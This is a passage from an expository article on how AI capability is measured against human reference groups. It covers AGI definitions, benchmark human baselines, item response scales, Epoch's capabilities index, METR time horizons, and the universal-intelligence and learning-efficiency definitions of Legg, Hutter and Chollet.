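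Whether current systems count as AGI also depends on the definition used. Aguilera Briones took the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several kinds of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on psychological tests or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so other researchers might reach different verdicts.

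### Skilled adults and top professionals

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a ladder of levels for Google DeepMind. From the second level up, they compare AI with people who already have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, the reference group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the levels:

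| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |

The level above these is Superhuman, for systems that outperform everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one kind of task, and a general version, for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The copy of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as examples of Virtuoso Narrow AI. No system had reached Competent AGI, the level that Aguilera Briones considers closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

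The reference group changes from unskilled people at the first level to skilled people at the second. The model in the programming example outperforms 97% of adults but is still at the Emerging level because it is only at the 40th percentile of programmers. A system could improve a great deal and remain at this level. Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of 2023 at Emerging AGI, but that is weak evidence of where today's models belong.

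The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter standard. The institute asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records when AGI would arrive, defining it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. It is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if workers get better with the help of AI.

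No person comes close to meeting this definition. A tax lawyer at the 90th percentile of her profession would be a very poor radiologist. Morris and colleagues would classify a system that outperforms 60% of practitioners in every non-physical occupation as Competent AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute would not call it AGI, although it could do most office work better than most people who do that work for a living.

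Forecasts of AGI can give different dates because they compare the machine with different people. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Someone who predicts AGI by 2035, but means Competent AGI, may expect the same rate of progress as an expert who answered 2050.

The institute also describes its standard in two ways. A footnote refers to the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, about 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, but only one is the best. A forecaster thinking of the footnote would probably have given a later date.

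### Adults who finished school

Google DeepMind's newer framework uses a broader reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma.

They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

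Researchers would give the system and the human sample the same tasks for each faculty, ideally unpublished ones, and report the percentage of people the system outperforms. A system might be at the 95th percentile in reasoning and the 20th in learning. The people and the system should have the same instructions and tools. If only the system has internet access, a history question tests the people's memory but mostly tests the system's ability to search.

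The education requirement excludes many people with low IQs. According to census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024), 9% of Americans aged 25 and over had less than a high-school diploma in 2022. If education and IQ correlate at 0.56, as in Strenze's meta-analysis, and both follow a normal curve, excluding that 9% would remove about half of the people with an IQ below 70. The true share could differ, since some people with intellectual disabilities earn diplomas. In a country where most adults left school early, the same requirement would exclude far more people.

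On the same assumptions, the people who remain would have a median IQ only about 1.5 points higher than that of all adults. The requirement therefore makes little difference to whether a system is above the median, but it can affect whether the system outperforms anyone at all. Someone arguing that a model is generally intelligent because it outscores people with an IQ of 60 would find few such people in the sample.

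Burnell and colleagues explain that they want to know how well systems will do in real-world situations, which often require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only as adults and usually sharpen through formal education. This is a good reason if the question is whether a system can do skilled work, but not if the question is whether it is generally intelligent, because people who left school at 14 are generally intelligent too. The requirement also conflicts with the researchers' stated aim of capturing the full range of human capabilities. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google's announcement of the framework, mentions only a representative sample of adults, so people who read only the announcement won't know about the exclusion.

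Burnell and colleagues published the framework without scores for any real system. They show profiles of three hypothetical systems and say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps. Google offered $200,000 in prizes, with entries due by mid-April 2026, for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### What "above the median on everything" means

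Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the human sample. This is true of each faculty taken separately, but very few people are above the median in all ten.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of being above the median in all of them would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the chance is higher. If scores are jointly normal and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11, by the formula 1/(n + 1) in the discussion of the low tail.

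The formula has a short proof. Write a person's score in faculty i as

Xᵢ = (G + Sᵢ) / √2

A person's score in faculty i is G + Sᵢ, where G is a component shared by all ten faculties and Sᵢ is specific to that one. All eleven components are independent draws from the same normal curve with a mean of zero, so every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median in faculty i when Sᵢ is greater than −G, and above the median in all ten when −G is smaller than every Sᵢ. Since the curve is symmetrical, −G is also a draw from it. Each of the eleven draws is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability that the person is above the median in all ten faculties is 1/11.

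| Correlation between faculties | Share of people above the median in all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 6 |

By the same reasoning, 1 person in 11 is below the median in all ten faculties. At a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would therefore be better than only 1 person in 11 in all ten, and worse than another 1 in 11 in all ten. The other 9 in 11 would be better than the system in some faculties and worse in others.

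A system that matches the median human on everything would be ordinary overall but unusually even across faculties. On the same assumptions, a typical person's weakest faculty is about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, or around the 14th percentile. A system that was average overall and had no faculty below that level would be about as well-rounded as an ordinary person.

There is still a case for the stricter standard. An employer can give someone with poor social skills a job that rarely needs them, but a company that sells one system for every kind of work can't avoid the system's weak points this way. Customers could still combine it with other systems or leave some tasks to people.

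The difference between one faculty and all ten is much larger at higher percentiles. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, about 1 person in 600 is above the 90th percentile in all ten, and about 1 in 100,000 is above the 99th. Burnell and colleagues describe a system at the 99th percentile in every faculty as a match for almost anyone in the sample, but a sample of 1,000 people would have only about a 1% chance of including anyone with that profile. These figures are rough because they rely on the normal curve far from the mean, where it is least reliable.

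### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the range and level of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. The definition covers abilities that such a person often has and explicitly excludes the combined expertise of all well-educated people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition comes much closer to requiring that combined expertise.

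The score has ten parts, based on the CHC theory behind most modern IQ tests. Each part is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
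| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A model earns these points by doing specified tasks, often with a fixed pass mark, so the total is not a percentile among well-educated adults. The pass marks can be high. To get both science points, a model needs the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the top grade is often at about the 80th percentile or higher among test-takers. Many well-educated adults would miss these points because they last studied chemistry at 16.

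The researchers accept that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the test, and that a college degree doesn't imply such mastery. A typical graduate would therefore score below 100%, but without human results nobody knows by how much. If graduates averaged 80%, GPT-5's score of 57% would be 23 points below theirs, instead of the 43 points it is below 100%.

The scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would probably gain points for visual processing. GPT-5 got no credit there for visual reasoning, but GPT-5.6 has done as well on TrackingAI's offline puzzles with images as with words.

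### How an average can hide a zero

GPT-5's total of 57% includes a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. A human IQ score can also hide amnesia, as Henry Molaison's did.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that drops sharply when one domain is very weak. Instead of the plain average, Fourati uses a family of means:

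AGIₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, each out of 100, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. Low scores count for more as p falls. The formula gives the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) at p = 0, and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 to get a single coherence score.

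GPT-5's domain scores out of 100, in the order of the table, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their plain average is 57%. For p = 0.5, we average the square roots of the scores to get about 7.0, then square that to get 49%. The geometric mean is zero because one score is zero.

A zero also causes trouble when p is negative, because the formula then divides by it. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. How small that number is can change the result a good deal:

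| Value used for GPT-5's zero | Plain average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (taking the limit) | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% | 36% |

Fourati reports 58%, 16% and 24%, starting from a slightly higher total for GPT-5. If a tester gave GPT-5 1% instead of zero for long-term memory, its coherence score would rise by about half. Few tests could reliably distinguish 1% from zero.

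The coherence score also rises sharply when a weak domain improves. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its plain average would rise only three points, to 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, from 23% to about 54%. This would be reasonable if poor memory held a system back on most tasks. The formula is built on that assumption, and on the same assumption about hearing, which matters little in many office jobs.

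Fourati supports the 24% score for GPT-5 by noting that it is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence, because a different benchmark would give a different match. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in the same profile.

Fourati's criticism of averaging also applies within each domain. GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing combines full marks for speech recognition, partial credit for its voice, and zeros for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping rhythm and judging music. The geometric mean of those scores is close to zero. For a company that needs transcripts of its meetings, the full marks for speech recognition matter more than either average.

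### Where the human scores come from

Few benchmarks have a human sample as large and representative as Burnell and colleagues recommend, and "human performance" can refer to very different groups. *VISTA* (2026) compares an AI system with people on several benchmarks. For AI GameStore, a set of video games, the human reference is the median score of people recruited from a pool of 106 online participants. For Baby Vision, a visual test, it is the average score of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

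The ARC-AGI benchmarks have larger human studies. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For ARC-AGI-2, *Think Fast* (2026) reports 13,405 attempts by 407 volunteers, an average of about 33 each.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, chose people without special training for the ARC-AGI-2 study. It paid them roughly $115 to $150 to attend a session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Participants scored 60% on average, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Since most of the pay didn't depend on results, some people may have given up on tasks they could have solved with more effort.

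People "solve 100%" of ARC-AGI-2 in the sense that at least two participants solved each task, not that any one person solved them all. A model that scored 80% would be well above the average participant, but a chart that puts humans at 100% would show it as below human level.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. According to *VISTA*, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited 486 members of the public for 90-minute sessions, without selecting them for particular skills. Ten people tried each game for the first time, with a limit of 30 minutes. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that a game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and designers revised the games that fell short. Many games had six or more successful players.

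The foundation calls this an "easy for humans" threshold, but a game can meet it even if most people can't complete the game. If 1 person in 5 can complete a game, there is a 62% chance that at least two out of ten will. If half of all people can complete it, the chance is 99%.

The way the foundation scores AI systems sets a higher standard than the average participant. For each level that a system completes, its score is

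S = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system used and h is the human baseline. The system gets a small bonus for using fewer actions than the baseline. The foundation sets h by ranking the people who completed the level from fewest actions to most and taking the middle person's count, or the higher count of the middle two. If five of the ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-best performance, and if only two complete it, the baseline is the second-best.

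A person who needed 50% more actions than the baseline on every level would score 44%. Later levels count for more, so someone who completed only the first three of five levels could score at most 40%. Most members of the public would probably score well below 100%, even though people can solve every game.

Under the same rule, the 100% that ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2 means that the system used about as few actions as the median person who completed each level, which is a stronger result than matching the average participant. The comparison covers only actions. People had 30 minutes for each game, including time to think, whereas ARC Prize limits a system to five times the baseline number of actions and doesn't count its reasoning steps.

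## Scales based on task difficulty instead of human rank

A system's percentile can change because the people in the reference group change, even if the system stays the same. One way to avoid this is to measure the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, much as a weightlifter can report the weight she lifted instead of her place in the competition. Psychologists have used such scales for people for decades, and several research groups have built them for AI.

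### Item response theory

Most of these scales resemble item response theory, a family of models that place test-takers and test items on one scale. In a common version, a test-taker's chance of answering an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability.

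Suppose Ana has an ability of 0 and Ben an ability of 2. They each answer an easy item with a difficulty of −1 and a hard item with a difficulty of 1. Both items have an a of 1.

| | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 73% | 27% |
| Ben | 95% | 73% |

If Ana took a test of items like the easy one and Ben took a test of items like the hard one, both would get about 73% right. The model would still put Ben two units ahead because his items are harder. To find out how much harder they are, the test maker needs some people who have answered both kinds of item.

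Ben's odds of success are 7.4 times Ana's on both items. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, every item has the same discrimination, so the ratio between two people's odds is the same on every item. If discrimination varies between items, the ratio also varies, and on an item with a = 0.5, Ben's odds would be only 2.7 times Ana's.

If abilities in the norm sample have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Ben is at the 98th percentile. His ability, θ, gives his chance of solving any item whose difficulty and discrimination are known, which his percentile alone can't do. If everyone else improved, his percentile would fall, but his θ would stay the same as long as the test maker kept the old item difficulties.

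This version of the model still makes two strong assumptions: one ability accounts for success on all the items, and an item is equally hard for everyone with the same ability. The second assumption is measurement invariance again, and it often failed when researchers compared AI models' results in English and other languages. If it fails between people and AI models, putting both on one difficulty scale doesn't make their scores comparable.

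The units are also partly a matter of choice. The formula uses only the difference between θ and b, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions. We could also replace each value with its exponential, which would give Ana an ability of 1 and Ben an ability of 7.4, and rewrite the formula to make the same predictions. Equal steps in θ are equal steps in the logarithm of the odds, but they may not be equal steps in ability. Test makers sometimes claim equal intervals without the necessary evidence, as Beaujean and Parkin found for the standard scores of the WIAT-4, a Wechsler test of school achievement.

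### W scores and growth from childhood

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery that covers mental abilities and school skills, report W scores based on the Rasch model. The average ten-year-old scores 500. On a single test, each additional 10 points triples a person's odds of success on any item, so a 50% chance becomes 75% with 10 more points and 90% with 20.

The publisher, Riverside Insights, also offers a Relative Proficiency Index, which it considers more useful for planning teaching than a standard score alone. The index is a person's expected success rate on tasks that typical people of the same age or school grade perform with 90% success. A girl who is 20 W points behind her typical classmates would succeed on about half of these tasks. Her percentile would show how many classmates are ahead of her, but not how hard she would find the work.

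The scale still depends on people, because their answers determine each item's difficulty. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes a norm sample of 5,837 people for the latest edition, aged from about 3 to over 90. Because the battery has 60 tests, each person took about a third of them, over around three hours, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically. They recruited most heavily between the ages of 3 and 19, when these abilities grow fastest.

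W scores allow a comparison that IQ scores rule out, between the differences among adults and the growth of a child. An anonymous spreadsheet, *WJ-IV W_score functions*, fits curves to a table in the technical manual of the 2014 edition. For ages 5 to 17, it gives the average score for general intellectual ability as

W = 547 − 473 / age

Adults average about 520, with a standard deviation of 10.5.

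| Group | W score |
|---|---|
| Average five-year-old | 452 |
| Average seven-year-old | 479 |
| Average ten-year-old | 500 |
| Average fifteen-year-old | 515 |
| Adult with an IQ of 70 | 499 |
| Adult with an IQ of 100 | 520 |
| Adult with an IQ of 130 | 541 |

On a scale based on task difficulty, the middle 95% of adults, with IQs from 70 to 130, span 42 points. That is about twice the average growth from age ten to adulthood (20 points) and slightly less than the growth from five to ten (47 points). An adult with an IQ of 130 is about as far above the average adult as the average adult is above the average ten-year-old.

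These figures are approximate because they depend on curve fitting. The score also combines several tests, so two people with the same total can have different strengths. An adult with an IQ of 70 gets about the same score as an average ten-year-old but has decades more experience of work, money and other people, which the tests barely cover.

The scale also shows changes with age. The spreadsheet gives an average of 521 for people in their twenties and 516.5 for people in their fifties, while the average IQ in both groups is 100 by definition. In *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses*, McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues used an earlier edition to model how abilities rise and fall with age, with data from about 1,200 people tested twice.

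The spreadsheet's creator goes too far in calling W a ratio scale, because W scores can't show that one person is a certain percentage more able than another. The publisher's choice of 500 as the average ten-year-old's score was arbitrary. An adult who scores 520 is 4% above that average, but if the publisher had set it at 100, the same adult would score 120 and be 20% above it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

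Epoch AI applies a similar formula to AI models, but treats a whole benchmark as one item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard questions has a low α, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve.

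Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the benchmarks overlap enough to connect models that didn't take the same ones. Very hard or easy benchmarks barely separate some models. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score close to zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easier test of language understanding. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty make it possible to put all four models on one scale. A computer program starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

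Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its α at 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch rescales these values for its public index, where GPT-4 scores 125.8, GPT-5 scores 150 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

These numbers are unrelated to IQs, although they look similar. On an IQ scale, about 1 person in 250,000 would score above 167. Epoch used no human results in the fit and could have kept the original units, in which GPT-4 has 1.60, without losing information. GPT-4's 125.8 is also far from the 85 that TrackingAI gave it on the Mensa Norway puzzles. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting capability differences in terms of familiar models. For example, GPT-5 is 24 index points above GPT-4, so the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra is about 70% as large.

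The researchers acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. They chose one for simplicity, and the strong general factor among models makes that choice reasonable. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explained 81% of the variance on average. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern.

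When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data can't distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Estimates can also change as Epoch adds models and benchmarks. Epoch listed o1 at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one.

The index depends on which benchmarks people write and which they include. If researchers write many tests of mathematics and few of social skill, the index will mostly measure abilities that help with mathematics.

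The index doesn't show how a model compares with people. Epoch could place people on the same scale, but the results would be contradictory. The average volunteer did much better than GPT-5 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but most of the same volunteers would solve nothing on FrontierMath and score far below GPT-5. No single value of C would therefore describe a typical adult.

### METR's time horizon

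METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It has people with relevant experience do tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

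Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. It would succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

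| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours |

The values in minutes come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

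The reason is the same as for a human test with a low ceiling. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of it, and it has few very long ones. Suppose METR had ten tasks of 16 hours each and no other data. With β at 0.6, a model that solved six of them would have a horizon of about 26 hours, and solving one more would raise it by 17 hours, to about 43. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive because METR would have to pay several skilled people for weeks of work to time a single task.

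Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5, both close to METR's values. If we convert GPT-6 Astra's 167 back to the original units, the formula gives about 46 hours. The 46-hour figure is a rough guess because it extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the line, which covers only models from 2025 and earlier.

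The time horizon is easier to picture than an index value because it is measured in human working time, but this makes it depend on a reference group again. If METR had timed people who worked half as fast, every task would count as twice as long and every model's horizon would double. The people METR timed also lacked the background knowledge of an employee who has worked on the same software for years, and who might finish the task much sooner.

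A 16-hour horizon means that a model succeeds 50% of the time on tasks like METR's that take a person about 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it can do anything a person can do in two working days. The same model may fail to count the mugs in a picture, which takes a person a few seconds. The horizon also doesn't rank the model among people, because it gives no human success rate to compare with the model's 50%. A programmer who wants to know whether the model is better than she is would have to attempt the same tasks herself.

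### Demand levels

The capability index and the time horizon each describe a model with one number, while *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 numbers. José Hernández-Orallo, a senior researcher on the project, has worked on measuring machine intelligence for many years. Nature published a version of the paper in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

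The method, called ADeLe, describes each question by what it demands. Eleven scales cover abilities:

- attention
- comprehension and expression (two scales)
- forming concepts and learning from examples
- metacognition, such as knowing what one doesn't know (three scales)
- understanding other minds
- logical and quantitative reasoning (two scales)
- spatial reasoning.

Five more scales cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. The scale for work uses the logarithm of the time a competent person would need, so METR's measure of difficulty is roughly equivalent to one of the 18 scales.

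Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o use written rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a study of both what AI systems can do and what they tend to do, also uses these rubrics.

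A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, got 62% of the 3,785 relevant natural science questions right and has an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower the percentage to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Adding another model to the study wouldn't change the ability either. In ordinary item response theory, the difficulties come from the answers of all the test-takers, so the results for AI can shift whenever researchers add a new generation of models.

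Burnell and colleagues suggest that Google DeepMind's framework could score each faculty with an item response model, then use the human sample to convert that score into a percentile.

### How well demand levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a program for each of 15 models to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model would answer correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, as would predicting the model's average score for every question.

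| Questions | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | much lower |

The fine-tuned language model in the last column read the full text of each question. Judging by its results, the ratings contain most of what these methods can predict about success from the question alone. The language model needed 300 hours of training on a graphics processor for each model it predicted, whereas the program that used the ratings needed 4 seconds on a laptop chip.

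Predictions for models that reason at length before answering were 0.05 to 0.11 worse on new benchmarks than on familiar questions. The most advanced model in the study was o1, and the leading models of 2026 also reason at length, so 0.75 may be too optimistic for them. The scale has no upper limit, but the best models already answered many level 5 questions correctly, so estimating the ability of a much stronger model would require harder questions than the set contains.

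This method uses people both as raters and as the basis for its levels. Five of the researchers rated 900 questions between them, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. To make the levels comparable across subjects, the researchers based them on how many people could answer the questions. A question is at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would contain at least one who could answer it 95% of the time, but a group of 100 would not. About 3% of people could answer the easiest level 3 questions, and about 0.3% could answer the hardest.

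Nobody gave the questions to a random group of people, so these shares are a rule of thumb. They are also hard to reconcile with the rubrics for knowledge, in which level 3 is roughly high-school material. Whole year groups study that material, so even though adults forget much of it, more than 3% of them could probably answer a typical question.

An ability profile is more useful than a percentile for deciding which tasks to give a model. If a model's ability in logical reasoning is 3 and a task requires 5, the model will probably fail, and the gap in logical reasoning explains why. But the profile doesn't show what share of accountants are better than the model at quantitative reasoning, because no accountants have a profile. Testing a few hundred people on the same questions could fix that.

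### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went further in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence* and proposed a definition that doesn't mention people at all. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. The agent's intelligence is

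Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, which keeps the infinite sum finite and makes simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simplest and nothing in the other two would score 0.113. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simplest and the maximum of 1 in the other two would score only 0.095, although most people would probably consider it more capable.

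Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for every possible environment. A program that did this would have to know which shorter candidates eventually stop and which run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness estimated a similar quantity by generating random short programs, using them as environments and averaging agents' rewards. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, although it has no norm sample and no mean of 100.

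Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that there is no neutral way to weight goals and environments. The definition addresses this by weighting them according to simplicity, but it measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the choice of programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unusual choice can put an agent near the top or bottom of the scale. The objection therefore still applies to the choice of language.

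Υ is also hard to interpret. Even if someone could compute it, a value of 0.3 wouldn't show whether an agent could run a shop, and we don't know what value a person would get. Legg also helped develop Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, which compares AI systems with a sample of adults. The framework has a different aim, but researchers can apply it, whereas they can't compute Υ.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning

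François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or by building in the answers. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly

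intelligence = average of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Priors are what was built into the system at the start, and experience is what it has learned from since. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to play a new board game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A percentile based on their results would rank them equally.

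Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defines his terms by the lengths of shortest programs, which can't be computed exactly. The ARC puzzles are his practical substitute. Each has a different rule and only a few examples, so no one has much experience with the task. To make prior knowledge comparable, he limited the puzzles to what people know from early childhood about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry.

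This approach therefore still depends on people. Chollet chose human priors as the common starting point, people write the puzzles, and volunteers show that the puzzles can be solved. ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency against the number of actions people need. Chollet openly accepted this dependence, arguing that human intelligence is the only kind of general intelligence we know well enough to use as a reference.

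Applying the formula to a language model is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as experience. A model that solves a new puzzle from three examples has learned very efficiently if only the examples count, and very inefficiently if the trillions of words in its training data count too. Including the training data seems closer to Chollet's intention, but companies rarely publish enough about it for anyone to do the calculation.

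Learning efficiency also measures something different from a human percentile. A model that learns slowly but already knows accounting, law and programming may do more of an office's work than a faster learner that hasn't yet learned them. An employer who needs the accounts done by Friday will care about current skill, but she has more reason to care how quickly the system learns if the job changes every month or nobody has written down how to do it.

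## How wide the human range is and how fast AI crosses it

The human range is the gap in performance between the weakest and the strongest people on a task. Its width matters for forecasts because AI systems usually enter the range from below. If the range is narrow, AI may overtake the best people soon after it catches up with the weakest. A wide range could give people decades to adapt while AI is useful but still worse than most experts.

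### The argument that the range is narrow

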